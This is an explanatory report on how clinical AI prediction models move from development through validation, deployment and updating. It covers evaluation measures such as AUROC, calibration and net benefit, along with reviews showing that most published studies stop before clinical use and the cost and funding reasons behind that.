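# From Model Development to Deployment and Updating: How Clinical AI Reaches Patients

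## The stages of a clinical AI model and the measures used to judge it

A clinical AI model is software that learns from data to predict, detect, classify or write something clinicians use in patient care. Some models are short equations, such as one that estimates the chance that a patient having surgery for a colon blocked by cancer will need a permanent stoma. Others are deep neural networks, such as one that checks a heart tracing taken during normal rhythm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Both examples come from *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the statistics of such models.

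A clinical AI model has four stages. In development, a team builds it from past data. In validation, the team or someone else tests the finished model before any clinician relies on it. Deployment is the use of its output in patient care, and updating covers every later change, from a small correction of its probabilities to replacement. Most published research covers only the development stage.

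### One alert, from idea to replacement

A hypothetical hospital wants earlier warning of deterioration among patients on its general wards, defined as needing intensive care or having a cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Nurses already record pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, and the laboratory sends blood results. A model could use these data to predict each patient's risk every hour and page a rapid-response nurse whenever it reaches 10%.

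Data scientists do most of the development, and ward clinicians check that they interpret the records correctly. Before any modelling, they have to agree on which patients to include, what "deteriorate" means and what the nurse will do when the pager sounds. *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)* (Chew and Ngiam, 2026), which merges 30 earlier frameworks into one, adds two questions to settle before these: whether the tool is necessary and whether the hospital could handle the work it creates. The team then takes several years of past records, sets part of them aside, trains the model on the rest and tests it on the part set aside. The team has to split the records before filling in missing values, because filling them in across the whole dataset leaks information from the test patients into the training and makes the results too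 good. The test shows only whether these records can predict this event in this hospital. The next decision is whether to continue or drop the project.

Validation requires patients whose data were not used to develop the model. In external validation, a second hospital runs the finished model, unaltered, on its own records, ideally without anyone from the original team running it. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who had the event; if 5% of ward patients deteriorate, that means 2,000 patients. Next, a silent trial tests whether the model still works on the patients and data it will face in use. The hospital's IT staff connect it to the live record system and run it on current patients without showing clinicians the results. This can reveal problems hidden in old records, such as a blood result stamped 8 a.m. that did not reach the system until 10. Someone must then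 decide whether clinicians may see the model's output. At Duke University's hospitals, a standing committee with three specialised subcommittees makes this decision. Duke AI Health reported in *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* (2022) that the committee had 52 algorithms under review.

At deployment the pager goes live, and the work shifts to nurses, doctors and the people who train them. Besides predictions and outcomes, the hospital now needs data on how many alerts the nurses answered, how quickly they answered, what they did next and why they ignored the rest. A sensible hospital would start with one or two wards, then compare wards with and without the alert, choosing them at random if it can, to learn whether care changes and whether patients benefit. Depending on the results, it would extend the alert to more wards, change how staff respond to it or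 switch it off.

A deployed model may need updating when the conditions around it change. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) lists what can alter a model's performance after it leaves its developers: the mix of patients, the way staff capture data, local information systems, clinicians' behaviour and standards of care. Our hospital, for example, might buy a new blood analyser or open a surgical unit. Its informatics staff, or the vendor, therefore need a running record of predictions, outcomes and treatments. They need the treatments because a good alert prevents some of the events it predicted, which makes those predictions look wrong. They ask whether the model still suits today's patients and whether a changed version would do better. They can then leave it alone, adjust it, retrain it or retire it. A retrained model is to some degree a new one, so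 Chew and Ngiam's diagram sends updates back to the development stage. Systems that would change continuously, with no pause for such a decision, fit this scheme badly.

Other schemes divide the path differently. The National Academy of Medicine's *Health and Health Care AI Lifecycle* (2025) compares four of them. The US General Services Administration has three stages (design, develop, deploy). The academy's earlier version has seven steps, three of which are finished before anyone buys or builds a model, because the academy considered the design phase neglected. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, also has seven, but they focus on collecting data, building and testing, and end with retirement. The academy's newest scheme has five. A six-phase scheme from research on prediction models treats writing the software and assessing its impact on care as separate phases.

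These schemes all follow the same order but label the stages differently, and the labels can mislead. The academy's five-stage scheme puts trial runs on real-world data inside "implementation". Duke's scheme has four phases. According to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a 2026 review, it makes silent evaluation a separate phase and counts external validation as part of "model development". A model that has "completed development" therefore may or may not have been tested on another hospital's patients. The same caution applies to readiness scales, which grade how far a model has progressed.

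### Five measures and a table of 1,000 patients

Suppose the hospital runs its alert silently on 1,000 patients and waits a day to see what happens to them.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it did not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The nurse cares most about positive predictive value because it estimates how likely an alert is to be correct. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated for patients grouped by outcome, which nobody knows when the pager sounds.

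Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the event is. If the alert moves to a quieter ward where 1% of patients deteriorate, and its sensitivity and specificity hold, then among 1,000 patients it flags 8 of the 10 who deteriorate and 99 of the 990 who do not. Only 7% of alerts are correct, and the nurse answers about 13 pages to find one patient who deteriorates. Positive predictive value is higher where the event is common. Van Calster and colleagues examined ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data from 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour. Its positive predictive value was therefore 72%, even though its specificity was only 64%, far below the alert's 90%.

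Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is a poor guide when events are rare. The alert classifies 895 of 1,000 patients correctly, but an alert that never fired would classify 950 correctly, because only 50 patients have the event.

All these figures depend on where the hospital sets its threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It measures discrimination, or how well the model ranks patients by risk. Pairing each of the 50 patients who deteriorated with each of the 950 who did not gives 47,500 pairs. The AUROC is the proportion of these pairs in which the patient who deteriorated had the higher predicted risk, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.85 means the model ranked 85% of the pairs correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

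The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, not on their size. Calibration measures how well the predicted risks agree with observed frequencies. For example, four groups of 100 patients have true risks of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and exactly that share of each group deteriorates, 37 patients in all. A model assigns them risks of 4%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Nobody could rank these patients better without more information about them, but the predicted risks are twice the true ones and add up to 74 events. The AUROC is 0.72 with either set of risks. It is below 1.0 because a patient at 20% risk usually stays well. If a hospital pages a nurse when a patient's risk is 10% or higher, the true risks would send her to 200 patients, of whom 30 deteriorate. The doubled risks would send her to another 100 patients, of whom five deteriorate.

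Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although its predictions would then count against advanced surgery even for a woman who almost certainly has cancer. The real ADNEX has a mild version of this fault. Its AUROC was very good, at 0.91, but the 894 women had 23% more cancers than it predicted. Simple recalibration, the lightest kind of updating, brought the predicted risks closer to the observed outcomes, but it cannot improve how the model ranks patients by risk.

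Is a model with a given set of figures worth using? Van Calster and colleagues answer that no AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful", because ranking and calibration leave out what mistakes cost. They recommend reporting net benefit as well. Choosing a 10% threshold amounts to accepting nine needless visits for each patient the nurse reaches in time, so one false alarm counts as a ninth of a correct alert. In general, for *n* patients and a threshold *t*,

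net benefit = (true positives ÷ *n*) − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

The alert in the table has a net benefit of 0.040 − 0.095 ÷ 9, or about 0.029, which is equivalent to finding 29 deteriorating patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Alerting for nobody has a net benefit of zero, and alerting for everybody has a negative net benefit. In the four-group example, doubling the predicted risks halves the net benefit from 0.028 to 0.014 but does not change the AUROC.

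Guidance for researchers often leaves out predictive values and calibration. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, 2026) reviewed 46 frameworks and found that about 32% covered technical measures such as sensitivity and AUROC, while only about 16% covered predictive values or calibration. A team can therefore follow most published frameworks fully without calculating how many of its alerts would be false.

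### Accurate, acted on, beneficial

Even net benefit is calculated from patients whose care the model did not affect. It assumes that staff act on every alert and that acting helps. The claims that a model is accurate, that it changes decisions, and that patients do better are separate, but people very easily assume that an accurate model improves patient outcomes.

The 40 correct alerts may help far fewer than 40 patients. If the nurses were already worried about 30 of them, the alerts can change decisions for ten at most. A busy nurse, paged 135 times for 40 real cases, might skip some of those ten, and earlier treatment will help only some of the patients she does reach. The benefit might come down to two or three patients per 1,000, while 95 visits for false alerts took her away from other patients. The AUROC would not reflect any of these losses. Conversely, a mediocre model that prompts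 an inexpensive and effective action may do more good than an excellent one whose alerts only repeat what doctors already know.

Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a 2026 review of AI in women's reproductive health, describes a sequence that would also suit a deterioration alert. A silent phase checks that data arrive on time, calibration holds and the number of alerts is manageable. A pilot in the workflow shows whether clinicians understand the output, why they override it and whether decisions change as intended. Only an impact study can show whether patients' outcomes improve because of the model, and it needs a comparison group treated during the same period, since deaths on a ward can fall for reasons unrelated to the software. El Arab and colleagues similarly distinguish technical accuracy from performance that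 stays reliable, useful and safe in care.

Researchers have written reporting guidelines, which list what a paper must disclose, for most of these stages. TRIPOD+AI covers development and validation. Its 27 items, which Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) set out in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, apply to any prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. DECIDE-AI covers the first small-scale use in live care and emphasises safety and how people work with the system. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items to the general checklist for trials, including the version of the algorithm, how it fitted into the setting, how staff interacted with it and an analysis of its errors. Updating is covered least. Collins and colleagues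 list eight guidelines for healthcare studies that use machine learning, and none is for monitoring a deployed model, though TRIPOD+AI does ask for details of any updating that a validation study led to. They also warn that their checklist does not measure quality, so a fully reported study can still be a bad one. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a 2024 review of 65 trials, found that the median trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI items. The algorithm's version was among the items most often left out, and without it a hospital cannot tell whether the software it is about to use is the software that the trial tested.

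## Counts of published studies: how far models get

To see how far clinical AI models get, reviewers have collected the published studies in intensive care, neurosurgery, ear-nose-and-throat surgery and several smaller fields, and graded each study by the latest stage it reports. In most of these fields, at least 98% of studies stop before anyone runs the model in its intended setting. Because this percentage is a share of papers, it doesn't measure how many models never reach a patient.

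### Grading a study

Most reviewers use technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that originated at NASA. The health care version merges levels 3 and 4 because teams go back and forth between prototype and finished model, according to *Validating Digital Scribes*, a 2026 review of note-writing software. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) applied the nine levels to intensive care in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*. Ghimire, Chari and colleagues (2026) drew up a six-step scale, from T0 to T5, in *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*. The six steps match the nine levels roughly as follows.

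| What the study reports | Readiness level | T scale |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical problem or a proposed solution | 1–2 | none |
| Development and testing on data from one source | 3–4 | T0 |
| External validation | 5 | T1 |
| Release of a usable tool, such as a web calculator | none | T2 |
| A silent trial | 6 | T3 |
| A test of whether the model fits the workflow | 7 | T3 |
| An evaluation of its effect on care | 8 | T4 |
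| Routine use | 9 | T5 |

T5 also includes any model with regulatory clearance, whether or not a hospital uses it. Reviewers define the nine levels differently. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review, puts a silent trial at level 5 and routine use within an institution at level 8, where Berkhout and colleagues would put them at levels 6 and 9.

Each grade also applies to a paper rather than to the model it describes. If one team publishes a sepsis model in 2021 and another tries it on the wards in 2025, the 2021 paper stays at level 4. Berkhout and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow individual models from level to level, so their percentages do not show what share of models advance from one level to the next.

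### Intensive care: 1,263 studies

The review's search ran from July 2020 to June 2024 and found 1,263 studies. The earlier review it continued had found 494 in all the years before. Of the new studies, 936 (74%) were at level 4 or below and 302 (24%) reached external validation. The other 25 (2%) put a model into a clinical environment: five ran it silently, five tested whether it was feasible in the workflow and 15 measured its effectiveness. None reached level 9. Seventy of the new studies used large language models or reinforcement learning, in which software learns a strategy from rewards, and none of these got past level 5.

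The share of studies that externally validated their models, by testing them on outside patients, rose from 14% in 2020 to 34% in 2024. The share that went beyond validation rose from 1% to 3% over the same period, so teams still seldom take their models onto a ward.

The studies that got that far had different aims from the rest. Of the 1,238 studies at level 5 or below, 403 (about a third) predicted death, but none of the 25 above level 5 did. If mortality models had advanced at the same rate as the others, about eight of the 25 would have predicted death, and the probability of finding none by chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. Software that analyses images or video advanced more often, with 13 of 62 studies reaching a clinical environment. Of the 396 studies that predicted complications, five reached one.

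Berkhout and colleagues describe this as a shift in aims as models progress. They did not track individual models over time, though, and a likelier explanation is that some kinds of project were never going to reach patients. Hospitals record every death, so death is convenient to predict, and nearly half of the teams that developed a model used data from the same public database. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, complain that investigators often choose outcomes because the records happen to contain them and end up with predictions that call for no particular action. For example, a doctor cannot decide what to do next just from learning that a patient on a ventilator has a 40% risk of dying. By contrast, software that measures something on a scan does a job that someone already needs done.

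### Neurosurgery: 1,063 studies and a puzzling average

Ghimire and colleagues covered 2015 to 2026, a longer and more recent period. They placed 679 studies (63.9%) at T0, development only, and 332 (31.2%) at T1. They also found 34 studies with a released, usable tool, 15 with a prospective evaluation in the clinic, three with reported regulatory clearance or routine use, and no published impact studies.

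The review also states that 4.9% of studies, 52 in all, had reached clinical use. That count is generous because it includes the 34 studies that released tools, either web applications or nomograms (printed charts for working out a risk by hand). Releasing a tool does not show that any surgeon used it. Without those 34 studies, the figure falls to 18, or 1.7%.

Ghimire and colleagues pooled the AUROCs of the 451 studies that reported one and got an average of 0.86. The average was also 0.86 among the 241 studies with external or temporal validation and among the 71 studies that were not at high risk of bias. One would expect a lower average among externally validated models, since models tend to do worse on patients unlike those they were trained on. Taken at face value, this result suggests that a team loses very little by skipping external validation.

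The comparison can't support that conclusion because it compares two groups of models on different tasks, not the same model on local and outside patients. The tasks differ a lot in difficulty. The pooled AUROC was 0.91 for predicting whether a brain tumour carries an IDH mutation and 0.73 for predicting whether surgery would end a patient's epileptic seizures. Each study also contributed only one primary AUROC, which may not have come from the outside patients.

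In 336 papers, researchers developed a model and validated it on separate data. Only two of the 1,063 papers solely tested an existing model. A team whose model fails at the second hospital can rework it until it passes, or never write the paper. The pooled data give some reason to suspect this, since small studies tended to report higher AUROCs than large ones, and only 35 of the 451 reported a value below 0.70. Ghimire and colleagues consider that consistent with selective publication, but note that differences in task difficulty, and the way an AUROC's margin of error depends on its value, could produce the same pattern.

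They also make their own argument that results are inflated. Brain tumour research had a high pooled AUROC (0.87) and the smallest share of prospective, externally validated studies (2%), while research on blood vessels in the brain had a lower AUROC (0.84) and the largest share (10%). This argument is weaker than it looks because many tumour models classify scans, which is easier than forecasting how a patient will fare, so the gap may have nothing to do with validation.

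The spread of AUROCs across studies is more informative than their average. The 95% confidence interval, 0.849 to 0.862, shows only how precisely the review estimated the mean. The prediction interval, 0.68 to 0.94, shows where the AUROC of another comparable study would probably fall. To calculate it, the reviewers converted each AUROC to log odds, ln(AUROC ÷ (1 − AUROC)). On that scale the mean is about 1.78 and the standard deviation between studies is about 0.51. Two standard deviations either side of the mean gives 0.76 to 2.80, which converts back to 0.68 and 0.94. A model at the bottom of that range ranks about one pair of patients in three in the wrong order, compared with about one pair in 17 at the top. A hospital that knows only that neurosurgical models average 0.86 cannot tell where in the range a particular model falls. It will often lack calibration figures too, because the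 reviewers found a calibration assessment in only 36% of the studies.

### Other specialties on a common line

Liu, Fereydooni and colleagues (2025), in *Scoping review of deep learning research illuminates artificial intelligence chasm*, graded 444 deep-learning studies in otolaryngology, the treatment of the ear, nose and throat. They classed 99.3% as proof of concept, compared with 74% in intensive care and 64% in neurosurgery. Most of the difference comes from their grading scale, whose first stage includes any test on prepared data away from the intended setting, even one on another hospital's old records. The three studies that went further tested speech software with people in a laboratory.

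Two smaller reviews use the readiness levels. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems* (Siira, Johansson and Nygren, 2025) covers software that takes a patient's history or decides how urgently they need care. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* (2026) covers models that predict deaths around birth. The results for all five fields look much more alike if the line is drawn in the same place for each, between tests on collected data and tests in a real or realistic setting.

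| Field and review | Studies graded | Stopped before the line | Crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (Berkhout and colleagues) | 1,263 | 1,238 (98.0%) | 25 |
| Neurosurgery (Ghimire and colleagues) | 1,063 | 1,045 (98.3%) | 18 |
| Otolaryngology (Liu and colleagues) | 444 | 441 (99.3%) | 3 |
| History-taking and triage (Siira and colleagues) | 82 | 76 (92.7%) | 6 |
| Deaths around birth (*Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*) | 46 | 46 (100%) | 0 |

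Triage is a partial exception, as the only one of the five where a readiness review found any studies at level 9. One of the two level 9 studies examined how emergency nurses worked with an AI system, and the other examined who used a health system's symptom-checking chatbot. Neither is about building a model. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that they designed their search terms to find studies that develop models rather than evaluate existing ones, so their search was bound to find mostly development studies.

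The best count for updating comes from *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices for model continuity* (Otokiti, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which examined 390 studies from across medicine. About 27% had validated their model externally, 2% concerned a model in production, and 9% mentioned a plan or method for updating it. The 9% is low, given that a study only had to mention a plan or method to be counted. But the papers date from March 2020 to December 2021, so the figure describes reporting from about five years ago. It also partly reflects how few models were in production, because a team that does not expect to deploy its model has little reason to plan updates.

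### Results that never appear

These reviews can count only published studies. In *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025) started instead from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of planned and running studies. They searched the registry and journals for results from the 316 AI studies that had finished before 2021, and found none for 251 (79.4%) within three years of completion. The paper first reported 82.3% of 842 studies, but many of those had finished too recently for a three-year follow-up, and a *Correction* replaced the figure.

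Randomised trials had results more often, in 27 of 74 cases. Across all types of trial, 30% had results, compared with 61% within two years in an earlier study of cancer trials. Among the 693 studies without results, the team found only eight that had appeared solely as preprints. The search required a registration number in the abstract or a registration field, and an AI term in the abstract, title or keywords. Papers that lacked either were counted as missing, so the true share of undisclosed results is probably somewhat lower.

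It is hard to say how unpublished studies affect the 98% figure. About 70% of the 842 registered studies were trials or prospective observational studies, so the unpublished ones probably include many tests on current patients that reviewers cannot count. Their absence would make studies at the top of the scale look rarer than they are. But teams seldom register models built on old records, and nobody knows how many failed models go unpublished. If those outnumber the missing trials, the published record makes the field look further along than it is.

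### Products without papers

Companies can also sell a model without publishing a study of it. Only 3% of the publications in Otokiti and colleagues' sample came from vendors or industry, and the reviewers excluded another 80 studies because they were proprietary and did not disclose their methods. In otolaryngology, Liu and colleagues found no clinical validation studies, yet by August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised two AI devices made specifically for the field. Surgeons in the field were also using general-purpose software for dictation and note-writing.

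The numbers for medicine as a whole are much larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 1,357 AI devices with FDA authorisation by December 2025. It reports that 63% of hospitals using Epic, a widely used electronic record system, have adopted software that drafts notes from a consultation. It also describes a sepsis alert running in 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals. Reviews of a single specialty tend to miss such tools. Berkhout and colleagues excluded any model whose scope extended beyond intensive care, so their review omitted a randomised trial of a deterioration warning based on nurses' records.

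The number of published studies is a poor guide to how much AI hospitals use. The number of authorisations is also a poor guide because, as Stanford HAI points out, FDA clearance does not mean adoption. Study counts are much better evidence of what outsiders can check. A tool that runs in a hundred hospitals without a published evaluation is already in use, but a hospital considering buying it has no independent way to learn whether it helps patients.

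### How much of the gap is delay?

A defender of the field could argue that the models are still young. Live tests take years, the literature is growing fast, and a review stops collecting studies before the latest models have had time to advance. Reviews are also slow to appear. The 2023 protocol for Otokiti and colleagues' study, *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, gave that spring as the target date for results, but they were published in December 2025. Overviews of reviews add more delay. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, by Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025), covered 34 systematic reviews and found no evidence of routine, regulated decision support, but those reviews are very unlikely to have included the newest tools.

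A rough calculation shows how much the delay before live testing could matter. In Berkhout and colleagues' data, papers at levels 3 to 5 rose from 242 in 2021 to 367 in 2023, or about 23% a year. If every model got a live test after four years, this year's live tests would come from the models of four years ago, when the literature was 2.3 times smaller (1.23 to the fourth power). Reviewers would then find one live study for every 2.3 early ones, but they found one for every 50. Allowing for a four-year delay raises the share of models that move on from 2% to just under 5%, and an eight-year delay raises it to about 11%. The calculation crudely treats each paper as one model, but a plausible delay would still leave most of the gap unexplained.

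More trials are appearing, but they may not make up a larger share of medical AI publications. Stanford HAI counted 536 papers reporting prospective trials of AI for medical imaging in 2025, up 29% from 417 the year before. In a separate count in the same report, medical AI publications of all kinds rose by 83%.

Deng and colleagues think "translational lag" is too generous a term, because many projects never included translation. They point to nearly 250,000 publications on new prediction models by 2024 and to a review that found only 56 models in use. These numbers shouldn't be divided to give a rate, since they come from different searches with different rules. Still, their reading fits the intensive care data, where there were no live studies for the most common aim.

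*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) covers the 56 models and included only those that had been put into practice. For 18 of them, the publications described the implementation but did not study its impact. The other 38 had some kind of impact assessment, though four of those assessed only user satisfaction. Only seven of the 56 had been updated.

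## Funding, data and careers: why research stays at development

Researchers usually attribute this pattern to incentives. Funders pay for new models, free datasets make them cheap to build, universities reward the resulting papers, and hospitals have no obvious budget for running a model once it works. There is good evidence on what it costs to put a model into use, but the evidence on funding is patchy, and claims about careers rest mostly on opinion.

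### What the largest US funder pays for

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) examined 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal year 2025 and identified 9,363 (15.9%) as AI projects. Of these, 7,393 (79.0%) were in research or development and 1,372 (14.7%) were in clinical deployment or implementation. The other 598 were in neither group.

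A language model, GPT-4o-mini, first used each project's title, abstract and key terms to identify projects in which AI, as opposed to ordinary statistics, had a substantive role. It then labelled each AI project's uses, fields and data types from fixed lists. The investigators reviewed the results and revised the rules where the categories looked too vague. Their main revision, to disease areas, reduced the share of projects classed as "other" from 41.5% to 17.7%. They report no error rate or measure of agreement with human coders, and they do not define "deployment".

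There are two reasons to treat the coding with caution. In *National Institutes of Health–Funded Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research, 2019‐2023*, Le, Morrison and colleagues (2026) used the NIH's own AI spending category and found 3,449 active projects in 2023. Either the number nearly tripled in two years or, more likely, the language model counted many projects that the NIH's category leaves out. Nananukul and Kejriwal also describe mental health and addiction research as having "higher implementation rates" of 14.2% and 11.6%, although both are below their own average of 14.7%.

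The 79% also includes many projects that were never meant to produce a clinical model. About 44% of the AI projects (4,127) involve discovery, such as a search for drug targets or biomarkers. Excluding them would raise the share of projects in deployment to at most 26%, the figure if none of the excluded projects was in deployment.

Grant records cannot show whether the NIH turns down proposals for deployment or researchers seldom submit them. Only success rates by stage would distinguish the two. Grant records also miss some deployment that hospitals pay for out of operating budgets. Berkhout and colleagues state that most funding goes to new models, but they cite a review and two studies of implementers' views and did not measure funding themselves. *Translatability Analysis of National Institutes of Health–Funded Biomedical Research* (2022), an earlier study of 16,629 NIH awards by Eweje,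 Byun and colleagues, used citations to measure translation, but a model can be cited even if no hospital uses it.

Le and colleagues have firmer data on who received the money. NIH funding for AI rose by 233% after inflation between 2019 and 2023, while the NIH's total budget rose by 12%. Of 1,091 randomly chosen lead investigators, 70% held only a PhD. This group received 64% of the money, compared with 18% for people with a medical degree and no PhD. The study did not record co-investigators, so many of these projects may have had doctors on the team. Still, a project leader without a hospital post needs someone else's permission to change what happens on a ward.

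### Free data and expensive hospitals

MIMIC is a public database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Berkhout and colleagues' review includes 1,215 intensive care studies that developed a model. Of these, 562 (46%) used MIMIC and 447 (37%) used data from their own hospitals.

*Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* (2026) reports a model that predicts whether a bacterial infection will resist a common antibiotic. The model uses hospital records that are easy to obtain. Anyone who completes a course in research ethics can apply for access, and patients don't need to consent because the records are anonymous. The team wrote no protocol and did not register the study in advance. None of this is improper, and the paper follows the TRIPOD+AI checklist, but a team can do such work without speaking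 to anyone at the hospital that supplied the data.

Easy access to data encourages researchers to repeat similar studies. According to *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV* (2026), teams that build prediction models from the latest version of the MIMIC database follow similar steps. They clean the data, compare several algorithms and explain how the models reach their predictions. They typically predict death, kidney injury or length of stay. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, describe a cruder form of repetition in papers based on a US national health survey, many of which simply link one factor to one disease.

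Deploying a model is much slower than developing one. In April 2016 Duke's hospitals began a 12-month pilot of Sepsis Watch, a model that warns of sepsis in the emergency department. The model went live 31 months later. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) puts the staff time at about 8,000 hours, or roughly four person-years, excluding the many students and clinical fellows who helped. Engineers had to build a feed that drew data from the record system every five minutes. The hospital set up a governance committee and trained its rapid-response nurses. In the last four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building working relationships between those nurses and emergency doctors, who had seldom dealt with each other before.

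The 8,000 hours include developing the model. A project at the University of Wisconsin better shows the work that comes afterwards, because the team had already developed and validated its model, which reads hospital notes to find patients at risk of opioid use disorder. Building it into the record system still took 28 months. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) reports a total cost of $355,700, made up of $234,300 for staff, $109,800 for storage and computing, and $11,600 for training.

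Another hospital may have to pay for much of this again. *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* (Sendak, Balu and Schulman, 2017) reports that Duke spent $217,138 to validate a kidney disease tool and fit it into clinical work, and estimates that repeating such work across all US multihospital systems would cost $38.8 million. The model itself is a small part of the job, making up at most 5% of the code in a working system, according to an estimate cited in *Clinical deployment environments* (Harris, Bonnici and colleagues, 2022).

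| Project | Work covered | Time | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch, Duke | Development through to launch | 31 months | About 8,000 staff hours |
| Opioid screener, Wisconsin | Building a validated model into the record system | 28 months | $355,700 |
| Kidney disease tool, Duke | Validation and integration | Not given | $217,138 |
| Radiotherapy alert, Duke | Running the model by hand during a trial | Weekly | 1.5 hours a week (median) |

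The last row is an exception. *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic* describes a randomised trial of alerts for radiotherapy patients. The lead investigator took a list of patients, pulled their records, ran the model and entered alerts by hand for those with at least a 10% risk of needing acute care. The investigator could do this because Duke already had a data warehouse, and the method would not suit a sepsis alert that updates every hour. But the trial suggests a team can sometimes find out whether an alert helps before anyone pays for a permanent system.

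Shared infrastructure also lowers the cost of the next model. The Mayo Clinic built a platform on which a model can move from training to silent evaluation to live use without leaving the system. Zhang, Budhdeo and colleagues (2022), in *Moving towards vertically integrated artificial intelligence development*, call this approach costly, but report that more than 200 further models were at various stages on the platform. Most academic groups have no such platform and, according to the same paper, need engineers and software developers beyond their usual collaborators to get a model into use.

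### What a career rewards

The usual claim is that universities and journals reward researchers more for building a new model than for getting an existing one onto a ward. Harris and colleagues write that models built on stored data bring high-profile publications. Bitterman, a radiation oncologist who runs an AI laboratory at Harvard, says in *What Will It Take to Translate AI Research into Clinical Advances?* (2025) that developers compete on leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on shared tests, and that clinicians and computer scientists publish in different places. Bitterman suggests changing promotion criteria and funding to bring the two groups together. Both pieces are informed opinion, and neither draws on a survey of promotion committees or interviews with researchers who dropped a model after publishing it.

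Sepsis Watch offers some indirect support. Researchers at Duke had invented a method that estimated how vital signs and blood results changed between measurements, then calculated a risk from the resulting series. The first live version left out the estimation step because this saved engineering effort and barely affected performance, so part of what made the method new was not needed at launch. The paper about the deployment appeared more than four years after the project began, had 27 authors and reported no patient outcomes. A junior researcher on a three-year contract could probably have published several MIMIC studies in that time.

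Journals may be starting to change this. Berkhout and colleagues, citing editorials in *JAMA* and *NEJM AI*, say that editors increasingly value prospective tests. But editorials tend to change practice slowly. Editors have promoted reporting guidelines for years, yet only 207 of the 1,263 intensive care studies (16%) cited one.

### Who pays once the model works

A grant can pay for building a system, but the hospital needs money to run it for as long as it stays in use. Wisconsin's screener cost $106,100 to run in its first eight months, of which $101,400 went on staff to support the software. At that rate, running costs would exceed the original $355,700 in a little over two years. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* (2025) models similar costs for a cancer alert that is not yet in use. Deployment would be the largest cost, and the hospital would then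 have to pay for yearly audits, software updates, training and a quarter of a nurse's post to deal with the alerts.

Afshar and colleagues calculate that the screener cost $6,801 for each readmission it avoided, well below the $16,300 that an average readmission costs, but they leave out the $355,700. They also credit the screener with preventing 15.6 readmissions among the 267 patients who saw an addiction specialist. Only 34 of those patients were referred directly through the alert. At the earlier readmission rate of 13.7%, about five of the 34 would have been readmitted, so the alert cannot have prevented 15 readmissions among them. It may have prompted some doctors to refer patients by another route, but a finance director would be right to doubt the saving.

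The payment system also matters. If an insurer pays the hospital for each admission, software that keeps patients well saves the insurer money, but the hospital pays for it. Tools that create billable work don't have this problem. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a health system that expected to spend $1.7 million over five years on four imaging tools and still make a net gain, because the tools led to additional procedures. The review suggests that the same calculation could show a loss in children's imaging, where there are fewer scans. According to the review, no known published costing covers every stage from evaluation to monitoring.

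*A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022) argues for consistent, sustainable payment for AI services, priced according to each one's value and cost. Without a system like this, hospitals have a financial reason to choose tools that bring in revenue, which may not be the ones that help patients most.

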